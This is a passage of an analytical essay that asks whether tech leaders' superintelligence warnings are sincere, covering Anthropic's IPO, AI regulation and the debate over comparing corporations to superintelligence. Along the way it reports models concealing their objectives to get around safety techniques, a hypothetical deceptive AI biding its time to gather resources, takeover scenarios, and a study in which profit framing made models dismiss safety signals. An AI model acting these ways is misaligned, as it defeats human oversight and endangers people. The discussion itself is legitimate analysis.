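The simplest commercial explanation is that the warning advertises the product, because a machine that might end civilisation must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. O'Sullivan thinks this helps to justify enormous valuations for companies with no consistent path to supporting themselves. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) applies this argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about dangers that include rogue AI, mass destruction and extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the essay "a pitch deck too". It argues that the claim to be the responsible company is also a claim to an advantage over competitors,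 and that the warning about China makes the next funding round feel patriotic.

The seventeen-day gap is weak evidence, because a funding round of that size usually takes longer to arrange, and a company that is always publishing warnings and raising money will often do one shortly after the other. A founder can also advertise a powerful machine without calling it dangerous, as most of the industry does, and the leaders of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia seem not to have needed warnings of catastrophe to attract investors. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips and has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, told the New Yorker that year that he had never worried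 about the technology.

Sam Altman of OpenAI is a better case for the sceptics, though for a different reason. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *The Intelligence Age*, his September 2024 essay, did not mention extinction. If he had voiced the fear mainly to raise money, it would be odd to mute it just as OpenAI needed far more money. Voicing it may have been more useful earlier, when he was recruiting researchers to a non-profit, and more of a nuisance once legislators were listening. He may also have changed his mind.

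The sales theory best explains warnings from a company that wants to look more careful than its rivals. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety "central to its brand". The website The State of AI argues that warning about AI while building it faster has helped Anthropic commercially by setting the company apart from OpenAI, which its founders left. This advantage depends on other companies seeming less careful, so it explains Anthropic's warnings much better than it explains a fear shared across the industry.

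Another supposed benefit is power. O'Sullivan says that the builders of AI have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. His best evidence comes from OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit board that was supposed to put humanity before profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them along with him. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

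Anthropic combines a mission to protect humanity with an unusual concentration of control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, a trust of financially disinterested people generally elects the majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Founders don't need such a mission to keep control, though, since Zuckerberg controls Meta, Facebook's parent company, through special shares and has never claimed to be protecting humanity from AI.

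The last benefit on the critics' list is delay. An essay in the magazine Undark argues that "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" because calling attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI already does. O'Sullivan gives many examples. Amazon uses handheld devices to direct where its warehouse workers walk and to monitor their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poor countries, look at child abuse and sexual violence all day so that AI can learn to filter it, and many suffer psychological trauma. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. In his view, any time spent on aligning an imaginary machine is taken from these people.

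### Whether the fear crowds out present harms

The distraction claim has been popular since at least 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, one of the replies to it, quotes a Nature editorial from that year that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim depends on the testable assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

O'Sullivan's evidence comes from government. He says that President Biden's executive order on AI put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks, and that even the European Union's AI Act has a section on the dangers of future models. But President Trump had revoked the American order in January 2025, before the essay appeared, and O'Sullivan concedes that the European law does try to regulate present harms. His examples show governments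 paying some attention to future systems, but he gives no case in which that attention displaced something else, such as a bill on warehouse surveillance that failed because legislators were busy with superintelligence.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for a similar imbalance in scholarship. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. Few of these covered infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. The reviewers ask whether existential dangers are "wishful worries", a term they borrow for problems it would be nice to have in place of the real ones. Their finding is a fair criticism of those papers, because who owns an AI system surely affects what it can do. But it isn't evidence that existential risk displaces attention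 from other subjects, because papers chosen for being about existential risk would be expected to cover other subjects less.

The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets of headlines would differ only in subject. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various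 outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point rise was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

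One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The result did not replicate in the larger third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and too small to distinguish from zero.

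So a few alarming headlines do not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. The experiments are less informative about legislatures and newsrooms, where distraction would do the most harm. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, but a committee with limited time has to choose which risks to address. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than several years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones. Supporters of the distraction theory now need evidence about institutions, but they have mostly offered examples.

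### What the companies did about regulation

Companies that warn of catastrophe also invite governments to regulate them, which can work against their interests. In California in 2024, fear of catastrophe led to a bill called SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, helped to draft. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable. It addressed catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the largest AI companies, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

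A narrower suspicion survives this, that companies like the fear as long as it stays general. OpenAI's record fits it quite well. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to SB 1047's sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules belonged in Washington. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It first asked the sponsor to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm had occurred. After he amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

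California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had already joined federal or European arrangements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. While legislators were voting on it in June 2025, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position and that the bill might hurt smaller firms. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, when he ran for Congress. Both Anthropic and OpenAI praised the act after the governor signed a softened version. On this record, companies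 that warn of disaster will accept duties to disclose and tend to resist liability. Firms in other industries behave in roughly the same way, and this behavior doesn't suggest that the AI companies expect the disaster soon.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, suspects the opposite motive, that Anthropic wants regulation because the company would benefit. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law for the most advanced AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Here the phrase means that an established company obtains rules it can afford to follow but its challengers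 cannot.

The charge is plausible for testing and paperwork, which cost a rich company relatively little. The state laws are a poor example, because the full duties of the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out most newcomers. The waiting period would hurt a leading company most if its own model had to wait while rivals caught up. Amodei's plan would be a stronger case of capture if the exemptions and deadlines matched Anthropic's position, so the details of any bill would be better evidence than his essay.

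The belief that talk of extinction is hype also benefits companies that want no safety laws. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. Buchanan and Levinson discuss the general problem that critics of ideology live in the same society as everyone else and may have absorbed some ideology themselves. JD Vance, a conservative with close ties to technology investors, has made a version of the ploy argument that critics on the left made popular. Since the fear and its dismissal are each useful to somebody, their usefulness doesn't show which is right.

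### The share offering and the delayed training run

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 put its warnings before potential buyers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company also said that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

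The State of AI treats a company's warnings to investors as more serious than an essay, because the company is legally liable for them. But liability also gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders have a harder time suing over a risk that was disclosed. The length of the list is therefore better evidence of legal caution than of fear.

Mowshowitz found that the document Anthropic used to sell about $81 billion of shares mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company. Playing down the danger to investors is hard to reconcile with the theory that fear is the sales pitch. It is also hard to reconcile with taking the company entirely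 at its word. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and a person who believed that might be expected to emphasize it to investors.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else. The law is partly to blame, because a prospectus exists to inform buyers. He proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public.

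Not all investors treated safety as a selling point. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Morningstar's analyst advised investors to watch for safeguards that could slow new products. Anthropic had already rejected a condition that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. At least for Anthropic, this episode counts against the idea that talk of superintelligence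 is a way to avoid harder questions about the present, because surveillance is one of the present harms O'Sullivan lists.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have signed out of fear. But the Center had also gathered company heads' signatures for a 2023 warning about extinction, which critics often cite as marketing, and now fear of AI was a reason to attack an AI company in the week it most needed goodwill.

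On 30 November, eleven days after the sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This was too late to help sell the new shares. The delay also went slightly beyond the prospectus, which Mowshowitz had read as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But the sacrifice was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

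### Telling sincere, strategic and self-deceived warnings apart

A sincere tech leader who warns about superintelligence believes the danger is real and lets that belief guide decisions. A strategic one says whatever is useful. A self-deceived one believes in the danger but also believes, for reasons that careful scrutiny would show to be weak, that their own company should carry on. All three might sign the same open letter, so signatures are of little help in telling them apart.

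Comparing what leaders tell different audiences is a better test of whether their warnings are strategic. Someone who warns for strategic reasons would tell legislators one thing and investors another, and would talk differently in private. The muted tone of Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence of this, though Anthropic did include the warning, and any company softens its language for a share sale. The change in Altman's statements over nine years is harder to interpret, because an honest person who became less worried would also change what he said.

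A company's sacrifices are also evidence that its fear is sincere, provided that it makes them because of the danger it warns about. The dispute with the Pentagon was expensive but concerned surveillance and weapons. The training delay concerned the right danger but required little sacrifice. A long delay that let a competitor take the lead would be much better evidence than either. The New Republic similarly says that Amodei's proposals of early 2026, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, were too modest for someone who thought civilisation might be one or two years from disaster. By November he was asking for government power to block training, which is much closer to what the magazine thought someone with that fear would want.

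Neither test separates sincerity from self-deception very well, because self-deceived people say the same things in private and sometimes make real sacrifices. They can be recognized by a conclusion that never changes. The New Republic describes the pressures that would keep it fixed: if one company stopped, its employees would leave for competitors, its investors might sue, and China would continue anyway. Each of these may be a good reason to go on, but someone who wanted to go on would also find them convincing, and could cite them at every stage, however dangerous the machine becomes.

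The most useful evidence is therefore a commitment that a company makes before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it. Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own under certain conditions, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026, as the organisers of the November statement pointed out. It may have honestly judged that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but a self-deceived company would have dropped them too. January will provide a smaller test. Amodei has said the delay is for work on security and alignment, and Anthropic could start training on time whether or not that work is finished.

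## The reply that a resemblance to companies does not refute the risk

Superintelligence could be dangerous even if every tech leader who warns about it were insincere or self-deceived. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made much the same reply to Chiang in January 2018, a month after Chiang's essay came out. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he accepts the comparison between companies and superintelligence but rejects nearly every conclusion Chiang draws from it.

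### Alexander's objections

Alexander thinks companies and superintelligences are alike because both are optimizers that don't care about most of what people value. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy offline friendships, so in a sense Facebook knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on it. He expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also treats the likeness as ordinary. He says the central concept of AI is the agent, an entity that perceives and acts, and he applies it to corporations as well as robots. If the likeness follows from what an optimizer is, there is less need for Chiang's psychological explanation.

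This assumes that a superintelligence would be an optimizer, which Chiang doubts. When a reader complained that the post did not discuss AI itself, Alexander replied that he would answer an argument about AI once Chiang made one. The reader pointed out that Chiang already had, by saying that superintelligence was so poorly defined that it could take almost any form. Other readers answered that argument. One wrote that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Another noted that a harmless theorem-proving machine would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. These are good answers to anyone reassured by the vagueness of the idea, but they don't show that a dangerous form is likely.

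Alexander tests Chiang's inference by imagining someone who notices that fusion power plants would work much like stars, declares that stars are the real fusion plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build one on Earth. The conclusion is absurd, and the resemblance is even evidence against it, because stars prove that fusion releases energy. Similarly, companies that trample on what people value would be a working example of what the theorists fear. But the parallel does not answer Chiang's view that companies deserve attention first, since people can reasonably care more about a present harm than about one from something that does not exist yet.

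The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had noticed mostly the same errors before he read Alexander's post. Häggström (2018), in *Two excellent contemporary writers*, summarises Chiang as arguing that superintelligence and capitalism both relentlessly optimize for something that does not quite match human well-being, that only capitalism exists at present, and that only capitalism is therefore a real danger. Häggström says the last step does not follow, and he is right about the argument as he summarises it. Engineers should check the plans for a half-built dam before the reservoir fills, even though the dam cannot flood a valley yet. Chiang's own version is slightly better because he also argued, from the limits of AlphaGo Zero, that superintelligence was a long way off. That would make the worry less urgent, but it would not show that superintelligence would be safe.

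Alexander, a psychiatrist, is also wary of the diagnosis because he is very reluctant to assume that patients are projecting unless he knows them very well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that he was abusing the children. Their theory is harmful because it gives everyone a reason not to check on them. Chiang diagnosed what Alexander calls "an entire region of California" from public statements and business conduct. Even good experiments on projection in general could not show him what was going on in Musk's mind.

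Alexander adds that this sort of explanation is too easy to produce, and offers some of his own. Einstein was a superstar who helped science departments take money from the humanities, so he imagined stars that suck in everything around them. Nuclear physicists started with innocent discoveries about atoms and ended with destroyed cities, so they saw chain reactions in matter. Watson and Crick worked closely together, so they came up with a molecule made of two intertwined strands. The science is sound in every case, even though the stories about the scientists' minds fit it quite neatly.

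The parodies depend on puns, whereas Alexander himself grants that companies and optimizing machines share a mechanism, so the parodies do not weaken the claim that the two are alike. They do cast doubt on the claim that this resemblance caused the fear, because they show how easy it is to find a neat parallel. Chiang could have strengthened the causal claim by showing that people in other trades picture superintelligence differently, for instance that soldiers imagine a conqueror and doctors imagine a plague, but he offers no such comparison.

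Alexander's last parallel is with Hollywood. Film stars speak out about global warming, and in the months before he wrote, the public had learned of widespread sexual harassment in their industry. Nobody would conclude that global warming is a projection of the stars' own failings. He challenges his readers to find any way in which Chiang's argument differs, apart from the fact that people already accept that global warming is real. (He also says that the worry about AI did not start in Silicon Valley, which makes Chiang's case weaker still.)

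Another difference is that in 2018 anyone could look up a century of temperature records, while the case for fearing superintelligence consisted mostly of arguments. People with no time to study those arguments were partly in the position of the governors Musk had addressed. One such reader complained that the post was no more convincing than if Alexander had simply said that Chiang was wrong and asked to be trusted. This is a fair complaint if the question is whether AI is dangerous. But Alexander was trying to show that Chiang's argument fails, and it can fail whether or not AI is dangerous.

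### Whether Chiang was arguing about AI at all

Several of Alexander's commenters thought he had attacked a claim that Chiang never made. One, komponisto, read the essay as arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires fear AI. Another, ChuckleberryFinn, said that Chiang had only ranked the risk from AI below the risk from capitalism. He cited an economist's blog post, *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), whose author admired Chiang's fiction but complained that Chiang never makes clear whether he thinks AI is a problem.

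These commenters are right about the essay's emphasis. Most of it is about the conduct of technology companies, and it ends with an appeal to them. BuzzFeed News commissioned it for a group of pieces about the forces that had shaped people's lives in 2017, so a technical case against AI risk would have been out of place.

A third reader answered them by quoting Chiang's remark about the fears, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Chiang attributes the fears to the technologists' own failing instead. A few paragraphs earlier, he says that progress in AI does not make him worry about a superintelligence "waking up", and he calls the people who do worry "doomsayers". So Chiang did deny the danger, at least as things stood in 2017, and Alexander was entitled to reply.

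But Alexander overstates the case when he says that Chiang uses the analogy to prove the fears absurd. Chiang remarks near the start that the strawberry story "sounds absurd to most people" and then asks why technologists believe it. A commenter called Mellow Irony said, more accurately, that the essay presupposes the absurdity. The commenter thought this hurts Chiang's own case, because if capitalism is like an unfriendly AI, and only a crank would worry about unfriendly AI, then worrying about capitalism starts to look cranky too. This may be too harsh, since a comparison can work even if it refers to something nobody believes in, as when people call their landlord a vampire. But some people seriously predict unfriendly AI, and anyone who finds Chiang's comparison apt has some reason to take that prediction more seriously than before.

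### Turning the comparison into a warning

If people have failed to align companies, which are made up of humans and react at human speed, they have less reason to expect to align something faster that has no humans in it. In the post, the economist reads Chiang this way, as sceptical that people could control AI because they cannot control corporations.

Russell uses the comparison as a warning. In an interview that the NZ Herald carried, he asked people to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximizing profit. He said that it has human components but functions as a machine, and that it has "outwitted the rest of the human race". He proposes building AI that is uncertain about its true objective, which he thinks would make it more willing to defer to people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who also sees a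 likeness and calls the AI alignment problem "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". That problem is how owners can get managers, who know more about the business than they do, to act in the owners' interest. The law has many tools for addressing it but has never fully solved it.

The pessimistic inference depends on society having tried to align companies and failed. If, by Chiang's own account, it never tried with Facebook and Amazon, the outcome is weak evidence of how hard the task is. Where governments did try, as with car safety in Stross's account, they were late but fairly successful. A commenter on the economist's blog thought it might be easy to make AI ethical even if nobody could make Silicon Valley ethical. This has some merit, because developers choose what an AI learns from and can test it thousands of times before releasing it, while regulators have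 never had that kind of access to a board of directors.

On the other hand, most of the developers are companies. One of Alexander's readers, yodelyak, thought this was the real connection between the two dangers. In yodelyak's view, the most likely builders of a very powerful AI care about money first, so making society less ruthless would also make the AI safer. Chiang came close to this view in his 2023 essay, where he argued that a company would reject an AI with too many principles.

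People have also used the comparison to reassure. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, and offers this as a reason not to expect a nightmare from intelligent machines. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI alignment, describes three conclusions he has heard people draw from the same likeness. Some say that society must restrain or abolish corporations. Others say that corporations have made everyone richer, so misaligned superintelligences are nothing to fear. A third group hopes to learn from the laws and institutions that keep companies more or less under control. The likeness alone is not enough to choose between these views, because the choice depends on how the machine would differ from a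 company.

### Company and machine, feature by feature

*Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the fullest list of differences between the two. It was written for Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Nearly all of the differences make the machine more dangerous than the company. But the machine is hypothetical, so the list can show what a superintelligence might do if somebody built one, but not whether anybody will.

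| Feature | Company | Imagined superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mainly profit, diluted by what its people want | One goal, pursued consistently |
| Speed | Often slower to react than one person | Much faster than any person |
| Copying | Grows by hiring people who must then cooperate | Runs copies of itself that cooperate perfectly |
| Human members | Cannot act without them | Needs none |
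| Rivals | Many, of similar strength | Perhaps none, if it gets far enough ahead |
| Legal control | Courts can punish the firm and its managers | Courts may have no hold on it |

Yudkowsky points out that companies do not consistently maximize anything. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, or neglect the firm because of something else in his life. Alexander's readers argued about whether the market also restrains companies. One noted that a paperclip manufacturer stops when the price falls, whereas a paperclip maximizer gets no signal that the world has enough. Another replied that the manufacturer is maximizing profit, not paperclips, and asked what would make it stop pursuing profit. A third answered, "Other companies." If so, the restraint comes from outside the firm, and a machine without competitors would not face it.

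An AI that works for a company may also adopt the company's goal. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that a single sentence naming profitability as the main objective made language models more likely to dismiss borderline signs of a safety problem. Even mild wording such as "sound business judgment" had some effect. The scenario was simplified, with one document per trial. The effect was specific to borderline cases, but those are the cases in which a conscientious employee might have spoken up.

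Speed matters because it affects how long everyone else has to respond. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one thing. Posting a disk full of data has high throughput, but nothing arrives for days. Similarly, a large company can design an aircraft that no single engineer could, but it reacts slowly, and Miles thinks this is a big part of why governments can control it. Software could have both high throughput and low latency, which he says people have "never experienced before in a general intelligence".

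Companies also gain less than one might expect from adding people. Yudkowsky argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, its strongest player would still have lost to the world champion, because the other employees could not have helped much. Garry Kasparov once beat a chess team made up of everyone on the internet who wanted to play.

Miles built a toy model in which each person proposes an idea whose quality varies around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the team uses the best one. By his figures, the best idea of a hundred people averages about 125, and that of a thousand people about 135. These figures look too low, since the spread he gives implies averages of about 150 and 165. His point still holds, because ten times as many people add only about 15 points. The model also favours companies by assuming that managers will recognise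 the best idea when they hear it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake and that more or less won the game. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected it.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for something much more powerful than any existing group. A machine could run more copies of itself or, in Yudkowsky's account, become one bigger mind, which a company cannot do by hiring more people.

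Perhaps the most important difference is that companies depend on people. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have sometimes acted psychopathically toward the outside world, but they consist of people who would object to becoming paperclips. Chiang thinks that capitalism erodes the judgment of the people inside a company, and tobacco employees are evidence for this, since they kept selling a product that killed their customers. The two views are compatible, because employees seem to do little to protect outsiders but a lot to prevent anything that would kill the employees too. An AI with no human members would lack even this second protection.

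*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about governments. Modern states look after their citizens largely because they depend on them, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can ignore them more easily. Companies that replaced their workers with AI might resemble those oil states.

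A company faces rival companies, governments and a public that are all about as clever as it is. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might have no such equals. If the leading project is two months ahead and its AI begins to improve itself at machine speed, its lead could grow enormously before the second project catches up. This depends on the improvement being very fast, and whether it would be is disputed. If several AIs of similar strength appeared together, they might restrain one another as companies do, unless they found it easier to cooperate against people.

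Legal control depends on having someone to punish. Yudkowsky observes that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, but the people who arranged it would face the charges. This mismatch does a lot to keep companies within the law. An AI has no such people inside it, which is one reason *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a legal form like a company's, called an A-corp. Courts could then confiscate the assets of an A-corp that misbehaved, or dissolve it. One objection is that a deceptive AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do without the law. *How to Count AIs* answers that such an AI would seek resources even without A-corps, and by less visible means. That is a good reason to register AI agents. But a court can only seize assets from something weaker than the state, so the proposal suits the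 AI agents of the near future much better than the strawberry machine.

Yudkowsky concludes that it is a fallacy to call superintelligences no more dangerous than corporations just because corporations are familiar. He also says that anyone who calls corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable is derailing the discussion. That charge is true of someone who interrupts a debate about AI, but it is less fair to Chiang, who was writing his own essay on a subject he chose.

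### Grace's objection that the argument would also condemn companies

So far the comparison has served mostly to attack or defend Chiang. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turned it against the case for fearing superintelligence. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. She sets out the basic argument in three steps:

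1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, because systems that do are useful.
2. Their goals are likely to be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values or give them reliably to a machine, and most other goals create a reason to take control of everything.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

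Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals, because that is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly humanity's goals, and one that pursues only revenue might serve people well until it was strong enough to harm them. Corporations can also do things that no individual can. The argument therefore seems to show that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Hardly anybody believes that, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

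This method of criticism shows that the argument has a faulty step, though not which one, unless companies and AI systems differ in some way that the argument leaves out. Grace expects her opponents to say that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. She replies that the argument must then include that claim and show that AI systems are different. If they aren't, the future may look rather like the present, with powerful systems whose goals differ from people's but overlap enough that most people are glad the systems exist.

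Some critics of corporations would accept more of the parody than Grace expects. Doctorow says that limited liability corporations are already out of control, and Chiang's 2023 essay describes them destroying the environment with the help of AI. But neither predicts an empty universe, so they too need to explain why companies have done so much less damage than the argument suggests.

Defenders of the argument for AI risk answer by adding the missing premise that AI systems, unlike companies, have no obvious limit on their power. A company has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it employs a small fraction of the world's people, they only partly share its aims, and coordinating them gets harder as it grows. People will keep wanting AI systems to do harder things, such as curing every disease or winning an election against an opponent who also uses AI.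 By the time a system can do the hardest of these things, it may also be able to overpower everyone.

The reply meets Grace's demand, because the repaired argument no longer applies to companies, but it depends heavily on the added premise. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) says that AI systems will gain the power to achieve their goals because people will build or select them to be highly competent. Markets select companies for competence too, and no company has come to rule the world. The argument therefore also requires AI to have much more room to improve than companies do. Yudkowsky's points about speed and copying are the best reason to think it does.

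To take over, a system would also have to become much more powerful than the people and other systems around it. A modern soldier has far more firepower than an ancient one, and a few hundred modern soldiers could probably have conquered many ancient kingdoms. But no single soldier can take over a modern country, because everyone else's weapons have improved too and a coup needs accomplices he can trust. People may similarly get better at controlling AI, and use some AI systems to watch others. Defenders of the risk argument can reply that AI may improve faster than people learn to handle it, and that copies of one system may trust each other more than plotting officers do. Companies are not much help as a model for those copies, since nobody has been able to copy a company perfectly.

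Grace also doubts that taking over would be worth the trouble for most goals. She imagines AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In her scenario, people buy absurd amounts from Amazon and sometimes wonder if it is too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales. This is plausible for a system that still needs customers and could be stopped by the police, but it would be much less plausible if neither were true.

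*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects to Grace's choice of example. The strongest human organisations are governments, and their record is much worse. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Companies may have behaved better partly because governments would never let them own such weapons. The objection is a good one, because people worry that a superintelligence would have nobody above it, and governments come closer to that position than Amazon does. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, and the post ends by saying that governments' record may count for or against the argument.

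Grace calls the danger "a reasonable concern", but says she cannot see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### What each side has to assume

People who cite companies to play down the danger have to assume either that superintelligence is very far off or that it would share the weaknesses that make companies manageable. Chiang gave reasons in 2017 for thinking it was far off. Anyone who makes the second assumption would need to explain why software would react slowly or keep needing human staff.

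Those who use companies as a warning assume that companies are hard to control for a reason that would also apply to machines, such as the gap between a measurable target and what people really want. If the main reason is lobbying, or governments that did not try very hard, companies are weaker evidence about machines. To conclude that a machine that is hard to control could cause a catastrophe, they also have to assume that it could grow strong enough to make its mistakes irreversible, and no company has grown that strong.

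Alexander's reply to Chiang doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, since he claims only that the resemblance does not refute the danger. But most people who compare companies with machines assume that people will keep running companies, and Alexander had questioned this in *Ascended Economy?* (May 2016), where he worried about automating corporations as well as their workers. He compared the result to a strategy game in which players endlessly mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory where they can mine more. He admitted that the idea was weird and that he had probably gone too far. A company like that would have nobody inside it to object to an order or go to prison for obeying one, and Chiang and Alexander would have much the same reasons to fear it.

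## Whether the fear came from Silicon Valley, and who holds it now

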